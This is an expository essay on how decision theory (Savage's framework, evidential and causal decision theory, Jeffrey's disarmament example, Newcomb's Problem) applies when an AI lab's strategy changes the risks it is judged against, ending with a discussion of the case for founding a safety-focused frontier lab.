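# Evaluating AI lab strategies that change the risks they are judged against

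## How a strategy can change the risks it is judged against

An AI developer or government choosing a safety strategy usually compares how well its options would do in several scenarios for how AI might develop. In one, companies race each other and skip tests. In another, they proceed carefully, and in a third, anyone who wants a dangerous model can already get one. The planner often weights the results by how likely each scenario seems. The scenarios that matter for safety, with their probabilities, make up the risk landscape.

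The method becomes unreliable when the strategy changes how likely the scenarios are. Suppose a large AI company lists its scenarios, gives each a probability, and finds that releasing its new model early is the best option. It releases the model, its competitors hurry to catch up, and the racing scenario becomes more likely than the company had assumed. The probabilities on its list were wrong for the option it chose. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, has tools for this problem, though decision theorists disagree about one part of it.

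A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. A voluntary safety framework is a document in which a lab says, mostly without being legally required to, how it will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them.

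### Scenarios as planners use them

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and security measures contain most harms, to "Take-Off", in which AI systems with unintended aims pose severe risks while developers neglect safety in order to race. Departments test their policies against all five, so the office left out any intervention by the UK government. It also gave no likelihoods.

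Leaving policy out makes sense for a baseline, since a scenario that already contained the policy would be a poor test of it. But the office built its scenarios from six uncertainties, including how far nations cooperate on AI and how widely people can access the models, and a large enough policy could change either. This becomes a problem if a department assigns one set of probabilities to the five futures and uses it for every policy it considers.

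In other scenario sets, the labels make the link to policy clear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four scenarios: a coordinated global halt to dangerous AI development, a US national project that leads to American dominance, private development with light regulation, and a standoff in which countries keep AI at safe levels by threatening to interfere with each other's programmes. When American officials estimate how likely the national project is, they are partly predicting what they and their colleagues will decide.

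Convergence Analysis' essay *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* notes that one actor may be able to change features of the world that another must treat as fixed. Some features are outside any actor's control. For example, Anthropic has planned around optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how difficult it is to make AI systems safe, but no lab can choose how difficult it is. A frontier lab can, however, influence whether the other frontier labs race, because it is one of the competitors they are racing against.

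### Acts, states and outcomes

The lab with the new model can lay out its choice as a table. Suppose it can release the model now or hold it back for six more months of testing, and it is unsure whether its rivals will rush. It scores each combination from 0 to 100, counting safety and its own revenue and influence. All the numbers are invented.

| | Rivals rush | Rivals take their time |
|---|---|---|
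| Release now | 40 | 80 |
| Hold for six months | 30 | 70 |

The rows are acts, the options the lab can choose. The columns are states, the ways the world might be. Each cell represents the outcome that its act and state together determine, and the number in it is the outcome's utility, a measure of how good the lab considers it. This scheme of acts, states and outcomes comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*.

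An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by the probability of each column. If the lab thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rivals will rush, releasing has an expected utility of 52 and holding has an expected utility of 42. This is a fixed-probability assessment, meaning that it uses the same scenario probabilities for every act.

The lab might think it can ignore the probabilities, because releasing is ten points better whether or not the rivals rush. One act dominates another if it gives a better outcome in every state, and choosing the dominant act seems like common sense.

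### The student who does not study

Ignoring how a choice affects the outcome can also be a plain mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns numbers to the case. Each cell below gives the utility of the outcome and, in brackets, the probability of the result for a student who takes that row's act.

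| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 (0.9) | −8 (0.1) |
| Don't study | 5 (0.2) | −2 (0.8) |

Not studying dominates studying, with a utility four points higher if the student passes and six points higher if the student fails. It therefore has the higher expected utility whenever the student uses the same chance of passing for both options. But studying raises the chance of passing from 20 percent to 90 percent. With these probabilities, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has an expected utility of −0.6.

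The student's argument doesn't depend on how much studying helps. It would be the same even if studying guaranteed a pass and not studying guaranteed a fail, in which case the student would really be choosing between utilities of 1 and −2. The mistake is in treating passing and failing as fixed when they depend largely on the student's choice, not in the utilities in the table.

The argument lacks act-state independence, the condition that each state's probability is the same whichever act the agent chooses. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, David Schmidtz and Sarah Wright say that to use dominance reasoning safely, one must first divide the possible states so that their probabilities do not depend on the act, and then check that one act still dominates under that division.

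Insurers have long experience with the same failure. In the chapter *Decision Problems*, Richard Bradley gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy health insurance, with "good health" and "poor health" as the possible states. Buying the policy may make the buyer less careful, which makes poor health more likely. Fire insurance can even lead to arson. An insurer that priced its policies on the fire rate among uninsured houses would lose money, even if it had measured that rate perfectly.

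The lab's table has this flaw too. Say its rivals have an 80 percent chance of rushing if it releases and a 40 percent chance if it holds. With these probabilities, releasing scores 48 and holding scores 54, so the ranking flips although no utility has changed. Given these utilities, holding wins whenever a release would raise the chance of a rush by more than 25 percentage points. The lab therefore needs to estimate how much a release would raise that chance, and a better estimate of the overall chance of a rush can't replace this.

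The original 70 percent is what the lab should believe if it is 75 percent confident that it will release, since three quarters of 80 plus one quarter of 40 is 70. An honest forecast of the landscape therefore includes a guess about the lab's own decision, and the result is too low if the lab releases and too high if it doesn't.

### Four ways a choice bears on the landscape

A lab's strategy most directly changes the risks it is judged against by changing the hazard from the lab's own systems, meaning the rate at which they threaten to cause a catastrophe. A model of competing AI firms by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as described by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, assumes that a firm can't use the resources it puts into speed to make its systems safer. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety research and institutional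 preparedness advance at a steady pace, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable AI has got ahead of them. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so the leader's decision to press on affects the other firm's risk as well as its own.

A lab can also change what its rivals do. After Google released its Gemini 3 Pro model in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and delayed several projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo denied the release was a reaction, saying that the model had been in the works for many months and that the code red had helped but had not set the date. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but its executives also said that outside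 customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean it was finished before the code red. Either way, Google's release led OpenAI to shift resources. The reverse happened in 2022, when Google had its own "code red" over ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025).

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on reactions of this kind. In the experiment, 338 participants played two-player races lasting at least five rounds. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

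The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent had done so, and this result held in every version of the regression. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that pattern was less robust. The experimenters did not assign opponents' moves at random, and players in a game are not companies, so these findings are suggestive at most. Rivals may also copy restraint only in part. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), when one lab slows down, the others slow down by less.

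Governments, attackers and defenders also react to what labs do. A lab that publishes its weights changes what attackers can do, and it cannot easily undo this. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. A lab that gives a model to defenders before anyone else hopes to improve their odds against attackers. Many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into formal requirements, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. If legislators borrow from what labs already do, a lab that writes a strict framework or weakens an existing one may also be helping to shape the rules for its competitors.

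In all these cases the lab's choice causes the change, but sometimes a choice is only evidence of what similar actors will do. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two isolated people each do better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the two are also psychological twins who know they think alike. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other is cooperating too, even though neither can affect what the other does.

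Two frontier labs could be in something like this position. They hire from the same pool, face similar investors and read the same research. Suppose each is privately deciding, in the same week, whether to skip a slow safety test. If one lab is persuaded to skip it, it has some evidence that the other probably was too, but its decision doesn't affect the other lab's.

A lab's choice may influence what a rival does, or it may only be evidence of what the rival would have done anyway. Asking what the rival would have done had the lab chosen otherwise separates these cases in principle, but they can look identical from outside. Two labs that launch models a few weeks apart may be reacting to each other, or each may have been working for months towards a launch in the same season.

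### Three treatments

Decision theorists handle act-dependent risks in three main ways. In the Savage-style treatment, a lab uses the same probabilities for all its acts but redescribes the states so that no act can affect them. It replaces "rivals rush" with states such as "rivals rush only if we release" and "rivals rush whatever we do", which describe how the rivals are already disposed to react. Bradley warns that such states can be very difficult to find, and in the insurance case it would mean identifying every factor that links buying a policy to falling ill.

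Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a lab evaluates each act using the probability of each state given that it chooses that act, so the probabilities can differ from act to act. Any link between the act and the state counts, whether the lab influences its rivals or similar labs simply tend to make the same decision.

Causal decision theory (CDT) also lets the probabilities differ between acts, but only to the extent that the acts cause the difference. A lab that follows CDT counts the hazard from its own systems and the reactions of rivals, governments, attackers and defenders. It ignores what its choice indicates about labs it does not affect.

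If rivals are 40 percentage points more likely to rush after a release because they watch the lab and respond, all three treatments favour holding, by 54 to 48. If the whole gap instead comes from labs that think alike and decide in secret, EDT still favours holding, but CDT favours releasing, because releasing is ten points better whatever the rivals have already decided. The Savage-style treatment gives no verdict of its own in this second case. Savage wanted states that the act neither influences nor makes more or less probable, and no states that settle the outcome meet both requirements here. If the lab cannot influence such a state, the state must already fix what the rivals do, which is correlated with the lab's choice.

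## Nuclear disarmament: three ways to repair a bad argument

Near the start of *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey discusses an argument for nuclear disarmament. A country must decide whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons. If war comes, it will be less terrible without nuclear weapons. If peace lasts, it will be a better peace without them, because the weapons can cause accidents. So the country should disarm, and it doesn't need to work out how likely war is.

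Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* puts illustrative numbers on the example. The country knows that its rival will follow its lead, so both sides will have the weapons if it arms and neither will if it disarms. Each cell below gives the outcome's utility and, in brackets, the probability that an advocate of nuclear deterrence might assign to war or peace given that row's act.

| | War | Peace |
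|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 (0.1) | 0 (0.9) |
| Disarm | −50 (0.8) | 50 (0.2) |

Disarming dominates arming because its utility is 50 points higher in both columns. If the country used the same probability of war for both acts, disarming would have an expected utility 50 points higher, whatever that probability was. But the deterrence advocate thinks that two countries with nuclear weapons will be too frightened to fight. If the chance of war is 10 percent after arming and 80 percent after disarming, the expected utility is −10 for arming and −30 for disarming.

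Jeffrey, quoted in the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), says the argument needs an extra premise, that war is equally probable whether or not the country disarms. Advocates of deterrence deny this premise, which is called act-state independence.

Rejecting the argument does not settle the question in favour of arming. With these utilities, arming comes out ahead only if disarming would raise the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points, a much stronger claim than that nuclear weapons deter some wars. According to the same post, Jeffrey's discussion also allows for a disarmer who accepts that the weapons deter war but thinks they make accidental war more likely. If accidents raised the chance of war between armed countries from 10 to 35 percent, arming would score −35 and disarming would come out ahead. The utilities can also be disputed. The post's author supports disarmament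 but expects that disarmed countries would probably build the weapons again, in which case a war that began without them might not be much less terrible.

### Why the argument looks valid

The argument for disarming, like the student's argument for not studying, has the form of an ordinary proof by cases. Disarming is better if there is war and better if there is peace, and one or the other must happen. It is odd that such a simple inference could go wrong.

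Charlow's *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision* examines the same pattern with a smoker who would much rather avoid cancer. If he is going to get cancer, smoking is better for him, and if he isn't, smoking is still better. Both statements sound true to someone reading them off a table of outcomes, but the conclusion that he should smoke is plainly false.

One response, which Charlow finds in work by John Cantwell, is to deny the premises. On this view, the value of smoking depends on what could easily happen to someone who smokes, including cancer, so it is false that smoking is better "if he doesn't get cancer". Charlow thinks this response dismisses a natural reading of the premises. He accepts them as true descriptions of the table but rejects the last step, because the table violates act-state independence and so is not a sound basis for a decision. The two sides disagree about the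 logic of "if", but both trace the bad conclusion to the same fault in the table. A country that wants to avoid the mistake can therefore check for independence without settling the logic.

### The formulas

Let A be an act, S a state, U(A, S) the utility of the outcome they produce together, and P a probability. The symbol Σ means that one adds up the results for all the states. Savage's formula for the expected utility of an act is:

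EU(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A, S)

The act does not appear in the probability term, so the formula gives each state the same weight for every act. Jeffrey replaced that term with a conditional probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A, S)

This is EDT's formula, in which P(S | A) is the probability of the state given that the agent chooses the act. Both Titelbaum and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* point out that the two formulas give the same answer when each state has the same probability whichever act the agent chooses. Jeffrey wanted a formula that would also work when the states depend on the acts.

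CDT comes in several versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in 1978:

EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A, S)

The expression A > S stands for "if the agent were to choose A, then S would be the case". Lewis published a different version in 1981:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A, K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does now. Lewis's formula has the same form as Savage's, with dependency hypotheses in place of ordinary states. Because these hypotheses already include the causal information, the formula can use ordinary probabilities.

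If the deterrence advocate is right that arming prevents war, the probability of war given that the country arms and the probability that war would break out if it armed are both 0.1. For disarming, both probabilities are 0.8. Jeffrey's formula and the Gibbard and Harper formula therefore both give −10 for arming and −30 for disarming. Savage's formula does not work with the table as it stands, because it uses the same probability of war for both options.

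### Four dependency hypotheses

To use Savage's formula, the country can redescribe the states, as the lab did with its rivals' reactions. Each state now specifies whether war would break out if the country armed and whether it would break out if the country disarmed, which gives four possibilities. For simplicity, the probabilities below assume that the two are independent.

| State | Probability | Utility of arming | Utility of disarming |
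|---|---|---|---|
| War either way | 0.08 | −100 | −50 |
| War only if the country arms | 0.02 | −100 | 50 |
| War only if the country disarms | 0.72 | 0 | −50 |
| Peace either way | 0.18 | 0 | 50 |

Arming leads to war in the first two rows, which have a total probability of 0.1, so its expected utility is −10. Disarming leads to war in the first and third rows, which have a total probability of 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30.

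In this table, disarming no longer dominates. It is still better in three of the four states, but arming is better by 50 points if war would break out only without the weapons, and the deterrence advocate thinks this is by far the most likely state. The original table left out this possibility because it compared the two choices only when both led to war or both led to peace, and never compared war after disarming with peace after arming.

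The simplifying assumption doesn't affect the result. The probability that war would happen whether or not the country arms could be anything from 0 to 0.1, and the expected utilities would stay the same as long as the other three probabilities adjusted to keep the overall chances of war at 0.1 and 0.8. The country needs to know only the chance of war under each act, which is fortunate because no one can observe both what happens when a country arms and what would have happened if it hadn't.

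The four-row table assumes that there is a definite fact about whether war would follow each act, which may be false. If someone doesn't toss a coin, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads, and wars can also depend on chance. Brian Skyrms avoided this problem in a 1980 version of CDT. His formula separates what the agent cannot influence from what it can, calculates each act's expected utility for each way the uncontrollable factors might be, and averages the results.

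For example, suppose the country thinks its rival is equally likely to be aggressive or cautious, and cannot change which it is. Against an aggressive rival, the chance of war is 15 percent if the country arms and 95 percent if it disarms. Against a cautious rival, the chances are 5 percent and 65 percent. Arming scores −15 against the aggressive rival and −5 against the cautious one, while disarming scores −45 and −15. The averages are again −10 and −30, and the country did not have to assume that anything determines in advance whether war will break out.

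### Actions that move the probabilities

Some economists have extended Savage's approach in another way, keeping war and peace as the uncertain events but adding actions that change how likely each is.

Drèze gives the example of a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. The storm may miss his route, do minor damage, or break his mast. He can sail alone or take on a volunteer crew. A crew doesn't change the chance that the storm hits, but if it does hit, a crew makes a broken mast less likely and minor damage more likely.

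Drèze treats the choice of crew separately from any bets the sailor might make on how the voyage will go. A bet assigns a payoff to each event, whereas an action such as choosing a crew changes how probable the events are. In Savage's scheme, an act only assigns outcomes to states, so it cannot change the probabilities of events.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, makes actions an explicit part of the theory and lets the agent's probabilities depend on them. In one example, a woman can take a test for a gene mutation that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and then decide whether to have preventive surgery. The surgery affects whether she develops cancer but not whether she has the mutation. Karni calls the events that actions can influence "effects", to distinguish them from Savage's states.

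In the disarmament case, arming and disarming are the actions, and war and peace are the effects. Titelbaum's numbers happen to fit the kind of model that Drèze uses in his sailor paper, in which an action can lower the value of every outcome by the same amount but does not otherwise change how the agent values what happens. Arming lowers the value of both war and peace by 50 points. It also cuts the chance of war by 70 percentage points, and since avoiding war is worth 100 points, that reduction is worth 70. The net gain is 20 points, which is the difference between the expected values of arming (−10) and disarming (−30). The choice then looks much like buying a safety device, and the country can see which of the three estimates (50, 70 and 100) it is least sure of.

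Drèze and Karni were mainly interested in how an observer could infer someone's beliefs from their choices. If a person won't pay much for a bet that pays out in wartime, she may think that war is unlikely or that money would be of little use to her in a war. An observer can infer only the product of the probability and the utility from her bets. If she can also take actions that change the probabilities without changing the utilities, the observer has more evidence for separating the two. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, disputes the common view that beliefs can be recovered from choices only when people can influence the probabilities in this way.

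### Does Savage's framework need independence?

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, wrote in 1999 that people can sensibly use Savage's framework only if each state is equally likely whichever act they choose. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli quotes this claim and argues that it is too broad.

He imagines a manager who bets on promotions at her company while an observer watches her bets. She decides whether her own employee is promoted, so she can set the probability of that promotion anywhere from 0 to 1. She can lobby a colleague about a second employee and move that employee's chance of promotion anywhere between one quarter and three quarters. A third employee works for a manager she doesn't know, and his chance of promotion stays at one half. The observer sees which bets she prefers, but not what she does to influence the promotions.

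For any bet, the manager will take whichever hidden action makes it most valuable. If Π is the set of probability assignments she can bring about, the value of a bet f to her is:

V(f) = the maximum, over all π in Π, of the expected utility of f under π

A person who maximizes this quantity can violate the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's central axioms. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some event, changing that shared amount should not change which bet a person prefers. Baccelli gives a counterexample with four bets, paid in dollars, on the manager's own employee and the stranger's employee.

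| Bet | Both promoted | Only the stranger's | Only her own | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 100 |

With bet 1, the manager promotes her employee and has an even chance of $50 or $40. With bet 2, the best she can do is refuse the promotion, for an even chance of $50 or $30. She therefore prefers bet 1 to bet 2. Bets 3 and 4 differ from bets 1 and 2 only in what they pay when the stranger's employee is not promoted, and in that event bets 3 and 4 pay the same amounts as each other. By the sure-thing principle, she should prefer bet 3 to bet 4. But she prefers bet 4, because it lets her refuse the promotion for an even chance of $50 or $100, while bet 3 gives her a choice between an even chance of $50 or $10 and an even chance of nothing or $100. Her preferences are not irrational, because changing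 the shared payoffs changed what was best for her to do.

So Savage's theory, which gives each state a single probability, does not describe the manager, but Baccelli argues that the wider framework of states, payoffs and preferences between bets still can. A well-known economic model describes cautious people who judge each bet by the worst probabilities in a set. Baccelli takes axioms for that model, replaces the caution axiom with its opposite, and obtains axioms for people who maximize the formula above.

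Baccelli and Joyce are largely answering different questions. Baccelli shows that an observer can describe the choices of someone with hidden influence in Savage's terms. He says that those who think independence is necessary usually have in mind what a person ought to choose. A government deciding whether to disarm faces that question. It knows its own options, and Joyce's claim implies that it will get the wrong answer if it uses one probability of war for both of them.

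Baccelli also deliberately leaves any penalty for the hidden actions out of his formula, to keep the model simple. This matters for disarmament, where arming itself subtracts 50 points. A government that ignored this penalty would arm even if arming only reduced the chance of war from 80 to 79 percent.

An observer also cannot tell from someone's bets alone whether she can influence the odds. The formula fits a manager who can bring about the most favourable probabilities, but it fits equally well someone who has no influence and always assumes that the odds are in her favour. Obeying Savage's axioms does not show that someone thinks she has no influence, either. Baccelli (2021) explains in *Expected Utility in 3D* that a person's probabilities and utilities can both vary with her acts in ways that cancel out, so that her choices look exactly like those of someone with a single fixed set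 of probabilities.

### When arming is only a symptom

In terms of Lewis's formula, CDT weights each dependency hypothesis by its probability, and EDT weights it by its probability given the act. The two theories agree about Jeffrey's example because the country's choice of act gives it no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

Suppose instead that nuclear weapons do not affect whether war breaks out. Half of all periods are dangerous, with a 55 percent chance of war, and the other half are calm, with a 5 percent chance. Governments tend to sense danger, so 90 percent arm in dangerous periods and only 10 percent in calm ones. In this version, weapons are useful in a war and reassuring in peacetime. The brackets again give the probability of war or peace given each act, and all the numbers are invented.

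| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −40 (0.5) | 10 (0.5) |
| Disarm | −60 (0.1) | 0 (0.9) |

A government that arms is probably in a dangerous period, so the chance of war given that it arms is 50 percent. If it disarms, the period is probably calm and the chance is 10 percent. With these probabilities, the expected utility under EDT is −15 for arming and −6 for disarming, so EDT recommends disarming.

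CDT favours arming. Since the weapons have no effect on whether war breaks out, the chance of war is 30 percent, the average of 55 and 5, whichever act the government chooses. Arming then scores −5 and disarming scores −18. Only two of the four dependency hypotheses are still possible (war either way and peace either way), and arming is better in both.

*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) sets out a newer version of CDT that reaches the same answer with a causal diagram. In this case the diagram would have one arrow from danger to arming and another from danger to war. To evaluate arming, one deletes the arrow into it, sets the act to "arm" and changes nothing else. The probability of a dangerous period stays at one half, so the probability of war stays at 30 percent. If one instead merely learns that a government has armed, the arrow stays and the probability of danger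 rises to 90 percent.

The Savage-style treatment does not by itself settle whether to arm, because arming is evidence about which of the two remaining hypotheses is true. The same problem occurs with the labs that think alike.

Causal decision theorists think cases like this show what is wrong with EDT. A government that disarmed to make war less likely would be making what Skyrms (quoted by Titelbaum) called "a futile attempt to manipulate the cause by suppressing its symptoms". The danger was there before the government chose, and disarming would only leave the government worse prepared.

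The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's Problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box. Otherwise, it has left the box empty. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that the million is inside, but cannot cause it to be there. Jeffrey's formula seems to favour taking one box, and many philosophers who thought that the player should take both turned to CDT.

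### A government that knows it is afraid

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT does not give the bad advice when applied properly. In our example, danger leads governments to arm by making them afraid, and a government knows whether it is afraid before it decides. It has already learned about the danger from its fear, so it learns nothing more from its decision to arm. The 50 and 10 percent figures may be right for an outsider who sees only what governments do, but they are wrong for a government that knows its own state of mind.

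Suppose governments are afraid in every dangerous period and never in calm ones. A frightened government should then put the chance of war at 55 percent whether it arms or not, which gives arming an expected utility of −17.5 and disarming −33. A government that is not afraid should put the chance at 5 percent either way, which gives 7.5 for arming and −3 for disarming. EDT now favours arming in both cases, as CDT does. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after an example in which smokers can tell from a "tickle" of desire for a cigarette whether they have a gene that causes both smoking and cancer.

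The defence works completely only if danger affects the government's choice through feelings and beliefs it is aware of. This may not be true of a large organization. Danger might also change which officials get promoted, or what intelligence agencies choose to pass on, without anyone noticing. Some of the correlation between arming and war would then remain even after the government accounted for its own fear.

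How much would have to remain depends on how afraid the government is. If it puts the chance of war given disarming at 55 percent, EDT favours disarming only if the chance given arming is above 86 percent. If it puts the chance given disarming at 5 percent, the threshold is 26 percent. So the defence is fairly secure for a frightened government, while a calm one has more reason to worry about what its decision to arm would reveal. The defence is also harder to apply when the correlation is with a rival that reasons in the same way, or when making a choice is evidence that the choice is unwise.

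Jeffrey came to doubt that such problems are real decisions. In a later chapter of *Decision*, he considers the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. He supposes that people with the bad version of the gene have a 90 percent chance of smoking and a 20 percent chance of cancer, while for those with the good version the chances are 50 percent and 1 percent. A smoker who starts out 30 percent sure that he has the bad version should put his chance of cancer at about 9 percent if he continues and 2.5 percent if he quits. With the utilities that Jeffrey assigns, quitting scores 1.8 points higher than continuing. But if the smoker learned which version he had, his chance of cancer would be the same whether he quit or not, and continuing would score higher by 4.2 points with the bad version or 4.96 points with the good one.

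Jeffrey argues that in an ordinary decision, only the probabilities of the acts change as the agent deliberates, while the probability of each result given each act stays fixed. In Fisher's case, the probabilities of smoking and cancer given the gene stay fixed instead, so the probability of cancer given smoking changes as the smoker becomes more confident about his genes. He is finding out what his genes have already inclined him to do more than he is making a decision.

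In the nuclear symptom case, the chance of war is 50 percent given arming, 10 percent given disarming and 30 percent overall, so the government must be exactly 50 percent likely to arm. As it becomes more inclined to arm, at least one of these three numbers has to change. Under CDT, the 30 percent stays the same, because the government's inclination to arm does not make the world more dangerous. An evidentialist who accepted Eells's defence would instead say that the government should have replaced the other two numbers once it noticed its own fear.

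Jeffrey's doubts explain why the example seems strange, but they don't help the government much. Even if danger strongly inclines it to arm, it still has to approve the weapons programme or cancel it. Eells's defence at least leads to a recommendation, which in this case is the same as CDT's. But some evidentialists don't want the two theories to agree everywhere, because they think taking one box is right in Newcomb's Problem and CDT is wrong to recommend taking both.

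### An objection about doing nothing

Vassend's main objection to EDT, which does not depend on symptoms or predictors, uses the example of a computer that usually works but occasionally freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairs and has no repair shop nearby. Leaving the computer alone will not change how likely it is to work, and tampering will probably make it worse, so the owner should leave it alone.

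Vassend argues that EDT cannot express this simple reasoning. In EDT, the natural way to say that an act makes no difference to an event is to say that the event is as probable given the act as it is overall. But the overall probability is an average of the probabilities given each possible act. If tampering lowers the probability that the computer will work, and there is some chance that the owner will tamper, then the overall probability must be lower than the probability given that she leaves it alone.

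For example, suppose that the computer has a 67 percent chance of a good week if its owner leaves it alone, and a 33 percent chance if she tries to repair it herself. She is 75 percent likely to leave it alone, so the overall chance of a good week is about 58 percent. Leaving the computer alone seems to raise the chance from 58 to 67 percent, although it does nothing to the computer. Conditioning on a hidden common cause helped in the fear example, but it doesn't help here because there is no such cause.

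EDT still gives the right advice in this example, since 67 percent is better than 33 percent. Vassend objects to its reasoning. People often have no precise probabilities for what each act would do, and they leave something alone because they know that doing so won't affect it and that meddling would make it worse. He also thinks it strange that the owner must consider how likely she is to tamper with the computer before she sets her overall probability of a good week, and can't simply match that probability to the computer's past record.

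An evidentialist can reply that the past record comes from weeks when nobody tampered with the computer. The owner should therefore use 67 percent as the probability given that she leaves it alone, and she can do this without calculating the overall figure. Vassend answers that she has used causal knowledge to choose that number. If EDT allows any amount of causal reasoning in choosing its conditional probabilities, it can give the same recommendations as CDT in every case, and the two theories no longer differ. This is a fair challenge to evidentialists who hoped to do without causation, but it does not show that an evidentialist who uses causal knowledge would make worse decisions.

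## Founding a safety-focused lab at the frontier

Jeffrey's disarmer went wrong by treating the chance of war as fixed. The argument for founding Anthropic also takes it as fixed that someone will build powerful AI. The company makes this argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet it builds AI and calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

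A group with these worries could instead study AI from a university or a small institute. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the founders did not think that would be enough. The worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how each method changes as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

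In the same essay, Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous systems. It said it generally did not publish work that makes models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, then began to deploy Claude once the best public models were nearly as capable.

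In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He says that a company run in the right way could make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. Comparing the risk with and without the company is right because it allows for the decision to found the company to change the risk.

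Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its practices to attract staff. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His account is plausible, but he has an obvious stake in it, and a rival's interest in a practice does not show that risk has fallen.

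### Does a new lab speed up the others?

Even if powerful AI is coming regardless, a new lab can make it come sooner and leave the other labs with less time for safety. Amodei accepts part of this, saying that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The problem is no longer hypothetical. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is "currently winning that AI race".

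The researcher Andy Matuschak wrote in notes headed *Anthropic* that he found the 2023 essay unpersuasive because it did not discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. He also wanted to know why the company's founders, funders and employees would resist their strong incentives to go faster. Amodei's Race to the Top is an answer to the first complaint. Amodei addresses the second by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

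*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) is the best-known case against building AI to forestall worse AI. Grace disputes an argument she takes from the blogger Scott Alexander, that pressure to slow down will mostly discourage the most careful companies, so the reckless ones will build advanced AI first. She replies that people often hold back valuable technologies. Her examples include human cloning, nuclear energy and vaccines against strep A, which US regulators barred from human trials for decades although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

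Most of these examples involve regulators or widely shared norms, so they are better evidence that a society can restrain a technology than that one group would slow anything by staying out. Another of Grace's points is more relevant to the founding argument. She suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force as either zero or overwhelming, so if no one can stop AI forever, they see no value in delaying it. Someone who makes this mistake will also think that bringing powerful AI forward by a year does no harm.

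In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander accepted that companies that care about alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) might have good reason to reach dangerous capabilities first. But he called this "all academic", because nobody knew how to align such systems. Winning the race helps only if the careful lab's safety methods work. Amodei thinks they can, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

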